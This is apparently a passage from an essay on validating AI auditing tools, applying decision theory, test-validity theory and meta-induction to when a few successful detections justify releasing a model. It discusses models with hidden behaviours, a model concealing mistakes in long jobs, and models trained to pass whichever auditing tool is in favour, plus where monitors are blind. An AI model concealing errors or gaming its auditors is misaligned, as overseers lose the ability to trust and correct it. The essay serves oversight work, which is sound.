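Jeffrey seems right about the final decision. The people who validate an auditing tool can't know whether a customer will use it on a toy or on a hospital's software, so they should not set one standard for everybody. But Douglas's point shows that a bare probability is not enough. Suppose one of the tool's five successes was a borderline case, such as the report that a model was "sometimes careless about medicine". The upper bound on the miss rate is 45 per cent if that case counts as a success and 66 per cent if it counts as a miss. The testers can report both figures, so that the customer can see how much the bound depends on someone else's judgment.

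### Whether to release the new model

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause the company and its users a loss of 100 units, releasing a safe one would cause no loss, and delaying either one would cause a loss of 5. If the probability of danger is *p*, releasing has an expected loss of 100*p*, which is less than 5 only if *p* is below 5 per cent. Before the test the company puts the probability at 20 per cent, so it should delay.

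The tool then reports "absent". Assume for now that it never raises false alarms and that the validation cases are representative of the new model. If the tool misses a share *m* of dangerous models, the probability that this one is dangerous is

0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8).

This is below 5 per cent only if *m* is below about 21 per cent. The table uses the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a run of cases without a miss, by the same 95 per cent bound as before:

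| Cases without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Probability of danger after "absent" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | Delay |
| 5 | 45% | 10.1% | Delay |
| 10 | 26% | 6.1% | Delay |
| 13 | 21% | 4.9% | Release |
| 59 | 5% | 1.2% | Release |

Five cases are not enough, and 13 are only just enough. If the tool also raised false alarms about 5 per cent of safe models, the probability of danger after 13 cases would rise to 5.1 per cent and the company should delay. The number of cases needed also depends on the stakes, as Rudner said it would. If the loss from a dangerous release were 1,000 units instead of 100, the probability of danger would have to be below 0.5 per cent, and the company would need 148 cases without a miss.

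The table is cautious because it uses the highest plausible miss rate. A company that only wants the lowest expected cost would use the average miss rate under its beliefs. With Laplace's rule, the chance of a miss after five successes is one in seven and the probability of danger is 3.4 per cent, so the company should release. The sceptic from earlier, who initially expected the tool to do no better than a coin toss, would put the chance of a miss at 40 per cent and the probability of danger at 9.1 per cent, so a company with that prior should delay.

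Jeffrey discusses a more extreme form of caution, the statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. He objects that this treats nature as an opponent who knows what each person fears. He grants that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says nobody has worked out when. It may be wise when the danger falls on people who had no say in choosing the prior. The company's users could reasonably object to bearing a risk that looks acceptable only to someone who shares its engineers' optimism.

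All these figures assume that the validation cases are representative. Suppose the company thinks the tool may be blind to dangers that appear only in long jobs, so that it would report "absent" whatever the new model did. After 13 successes, a 1 per cent chance of blindness is enough to push the probability of danger back above 5 per cent. After 59 successes, the company can tolerate a chance of up to about 17 per cent. Even if it knew that the tool never missed a danger of the old kind, it should still delay if it thought the chance of blindness was above 21 per cent. If the tool is certainly blind, a verdict of "absent" leaves the probability of danger at 20 per cent, however many models of the old kind the tool got right.

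### Raising alarms and clearing systems

A record that is too weak to justify releasing a model may still justify stopping one. Suppose the company also makes small updates to its older models, and about 2 per cent of these are dangerous. At the same costs as before, it releases them by default, because the expected cost of releasing one is 2, which is less than the cost of delay. Now the tool reports "present" for one of them. If it wrongly flags about 10 per cent of safe updates and detects only 55 per cent of dangerous ones, the lowest rate still plausible after five successes, the probability of danger rises from 2 to 10 per cent, which is enough to justify delay. With a tool that detected every dangerous update, the probability would rise to 17 per cent and the decision would be the same.

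The value of an alarm therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate, whereas the value of a clearance depends mainly on the miss rate. The company has not measured its tool's false-alarm rate, but it can often manage without it because an engineer can check an alarm by trying to trigger the reported behaviour. Suppose each check costs 0.1 units and only one alarm in 100 is genuine. A hundred checks then cost 10 units and let the company replace a dangerous release costing 100 with a delay costing 5. The engineer has no similar way to check a verdict of "absent".

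Many tools produce a score, and their users choose the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. As Douglas notes about tests for statistical significance, only a better test, such as one with more data, can reduce both errors at once. A company that uses its tool only to decide what engineers should look at can set the threshold low, as long as false alarms aren't so frequent that the engineers stop reading the alarms.

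*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes that everyone who publishes an evaluation should state its purpose, because the same evaluation may suit one purpose and be inadequate for another. Developers improving a model need quick results that help them find faults. People deciding whether to deploy it need wide coverage of possible failures, including rare ones that would do serious harm. An evaluation method that has worked in five validation cases may be adequate for the developers.

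The two uses are easy to confuse in practice. If the company releases an update because updates are rarely dangerous, the absence of a warning from the tool contributes very little to the decision. But if it releases the new model because the tool gave no warning, it is using the tool to clear the model, even if it calls the procedure something else.

### A test is valid for some claims and not for others

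Psychologists have long worked with tests that are good enough for one use but not for another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that researchers validate only a principle for drawing inferences from a test, not the test itself. Samuel Messick later argued that judging an interpretation's validity should include the consequences of using the scores that way. Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure in which testers write down every step from the score to the decision, then look for evidence for each step, especially the doubtful ones. The five premises about the company's tool are an argument of this kind.

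Denny Borsboom and his colleagues disagreed in 2004, arguing that a test is valid if the thing it measures exists and differences in that thing cause differences in the scores. This definition makes validity a property of the test again. It would not help the company much, because the company would still have to find out whether a hidden behaviour in the new model would cause the tool to report "present", and five successes on other models don't settle that.

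*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the first view to AI. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From that result, someone might claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the result than the first. The paper calls textbook accuracy a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, and mathematical reasoning a *construct*, an abstract quality that they can measure only through signs of it. The larger the gap between what testers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need.

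Salaudeen and colleagues consider the first claim reasonable because olympiad problems often involve techniques such as linear algebra. That is doubtful, since the problems are written for school pupils and designed not to need university mathematics. But the example still supports their argument, because a short test can check the narrow claim, while no similar test would settle whether the system reasons like an expert. If the system solves all of 59 questions chosen at random from the textbook, its error rate on that book's questions is probably below 5 per cent.

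They also argue that a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so there is no need to discard it. The company could make several claims about its auditing tool:

- The tool detected the planted behaviour in these five models. The logs are enough to establish this.
- The tool detects more than half of the behaviours that the company's testers plant in this way. Five successes just about support this, provided the cases are independent and typical.
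- The tool misses fewer than one such behaviour in five. This needs 14 successes without a miss.
- The new model has no hidden behaviour. This also needs evidence about models that work alone for hours, which no number of such successes can provide.

A score alone doesn't determine even a narrow claim about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, compare several theories that connect scores to abilities. In the simplest, ability is a model's average score, so two models that answer the same number of questions correctly are equally able. Another accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes strong models from weak ones, so it may rank the same two models differently. A third treats ability as a set of separate skills, so that working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Jo and Wilson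 want evaluators to state which theory they used, because it affects what the score means, but they don't claim that one theory is always best.

### Following the methods with the best record

The company may have no proof that any of its tools is reliable on the new model, but it could still ask which ones to follow. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz offers an answer, which he also presents as a solution to Hume's problem of induction. In *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), a talk at UC Irvine, he conceded that nobody can show without circularity that induction is reliable. But he thinks people can show that a certain way of following the methods with the best record is *optimal*, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any method they could have followed. He calls this *meta-induction* because it applies induction to methods instead of events.

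In *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2021) sets out the result as a game. In each round, every method predicts the next event, the outcome is revealed to everyone, and each method receives a score between 0 and 1. Imitating whichever method has the best record so far can fail badly. Schurz simulates four "deceivers" that predict wrongly exactly when somebody imitates them. They are right three-quarters of the time on average, yet the imitator's success rate falls to zero. He compares this to a stock that crashes because a successful forecaster recommended it. Auditing tools could fail in a similar way if developers trained their models to pass whichever tool was currently in favour.

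The strategy that works takes a weighted average of all the predictions. It gives more weight to methods that have done better than the strategy itself, and the weight of a method that keeps doing worse quickly shrinks towards zero. After *n* rounds with *m* methods, Schurz proves, the strategy's success rate is at least

best method's success rate − 1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*).

The last term limits the *regret*, which is how much worse the strategy does than the method that turned out best. The limit holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent, as long as predictions can be averaged and the loss from an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the separate losses.

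With ten methods and five rounds, the term is 1.78 × √(2.30/5), or 1.21. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the general limit guarantees nothing to someone with five validation cases. After 100 rounds the regret could still be 27 percentage points, and lowering the limit to 5 points takes about 2,900 rounds. These are worst cases, and Schurz reports that the average regret in realistic settings is only about a twentieth of the limit. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, adds that for some ways of scoring predictions the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is much faster.

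The guarantee also concerns an average over many rounds, while the company has one important decision to make. After 1,000 rounds with ten methods, the total regret may be as high as 85 rounds' worth of errors. The theorem would still hold if the company's combination of tools matched the best tool on 915 models of the old kind and then got the next 85 wrong when the best tool got them right. The best tool is also only the best of those available. Schurz (2020), in slides for his lecture *Meta-Induction*, accepts that an optimal method may be the "best of a bad lot". If none of the ten tools can detect a behaviour that appears only after hours of work, no weighted average of them can detect it either.

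Philosophers also dispute whether the result justifies ordinary induction. Schurz argues that scientists' inductive methods have the best record so far, so meta-induction justifies continuing to use them. Henderson (2023) finds no convincing argument that the justification transfers from meta-induction to those methods. Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot, but at best justifies following those methods for now, since they could lose their lead.

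The more serious problem for the company is that the game assumes players learn the right answer after every round. Schurz's strategy can use only methods whose past success it can observe. When a tool reports "absent" about a model that works alone for hours and nobody finds out whether that was right, the round produces no score. The weights stay as they were after the last case somebody could check, which was of the old kind. The company could update the weights by rewarding tools that agree with the majority, but this would favour tools that share the majority's mistakes.

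### Spot checks on the new task

The company doesn't need to learn the answer in every round. In 2005, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz showed that a similar guarantee holds when a forecaster learns the outcomes of only some rounds, chosen at random. The guarantee then depends on the number of rounds checked. So if checking answers to the new task is possible but expensive, the company can pay to check a random sample.

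Suppose the company changes its tool to read the record of each long job and report whether the model concealed a mistake. The new model completes 2,000 jobs in a test, and the tool flags 100 of them. Engineers investigate all 100 and find that the model did conceal a mistake in 40. They also pick 60 of the 1,900 unflagged jobs at random and reconstruct what happened, using system logs that the model couldn't alter. In these, they find three concealed mistakes.

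Three in 60 is 5 per cent, which suggests that the tool missed about 95 concealed mistakes among the 1,900 jobs. It would then have detected only 40 of 135, or about 30 per cent. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval for the share of unflagged jobs with a concealed mistake is wide, from about 1 to 14 per cent. But even at the low end, with about 20 missed, the tool detected only two-thirds of the concealed mistakes. If it had detected 95 per cent of concealed mistakes in validation, these 60 checks would be enough to show that the old figure doesn't apply.

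The engineers should choose the jobs after the model has finished them, so that neither the model nor the tool's developers can prepare for the check. They also need to check the jobs without seeing the tool's verdict. If they concentrate on the longest jobs, where they expect most of the trouble, they must allow for this when they estimate the overall rate. If the model conceals something disastrous in one job in 1,000, a random check of 60 jobs has only about a 6 per cent chance of including such a job. The engineers should therefore also investigate the jobs where a failure would do the most harm.

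A check can be worth its cost only if it could change the decision. In the release example, suppose the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the tool cannot detect the new model's dangers, and that otherwise it misses 5 per cent of them. After a verdict of "absent", the probability of danger is 7.7 per cent and the company should delay, at a cost of 5 units. Suppose also that investigators could find half of the dangers the tool misses. If they find nothing, the probability falls to 4.0 per cent and the company can release. Allowing for the chance that they find something, the expected cost falls from 5 units to about 4.1, excluding the check itself, so the company should pay up to about 0.9 units for the check. The check is worth less if the investigators tend to overlook the same dangers as the tool.

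When answers are too expensive to obtain even for a small sample, or become available only once people use the model for real work, the company can reduce its potential loss instead. If releasing the model to a few closely supervised users would lower the loss from a dangerous model from 100 to 40 units while avoiding the same delay, the company could accept any probability of danger below 12.5 per cent. Five successes on representative cases would be enough to meet that threshold. The supervisors could then check a random sample of the users' jobs, which would give the company its first measurements of how well the tool works on the new task.
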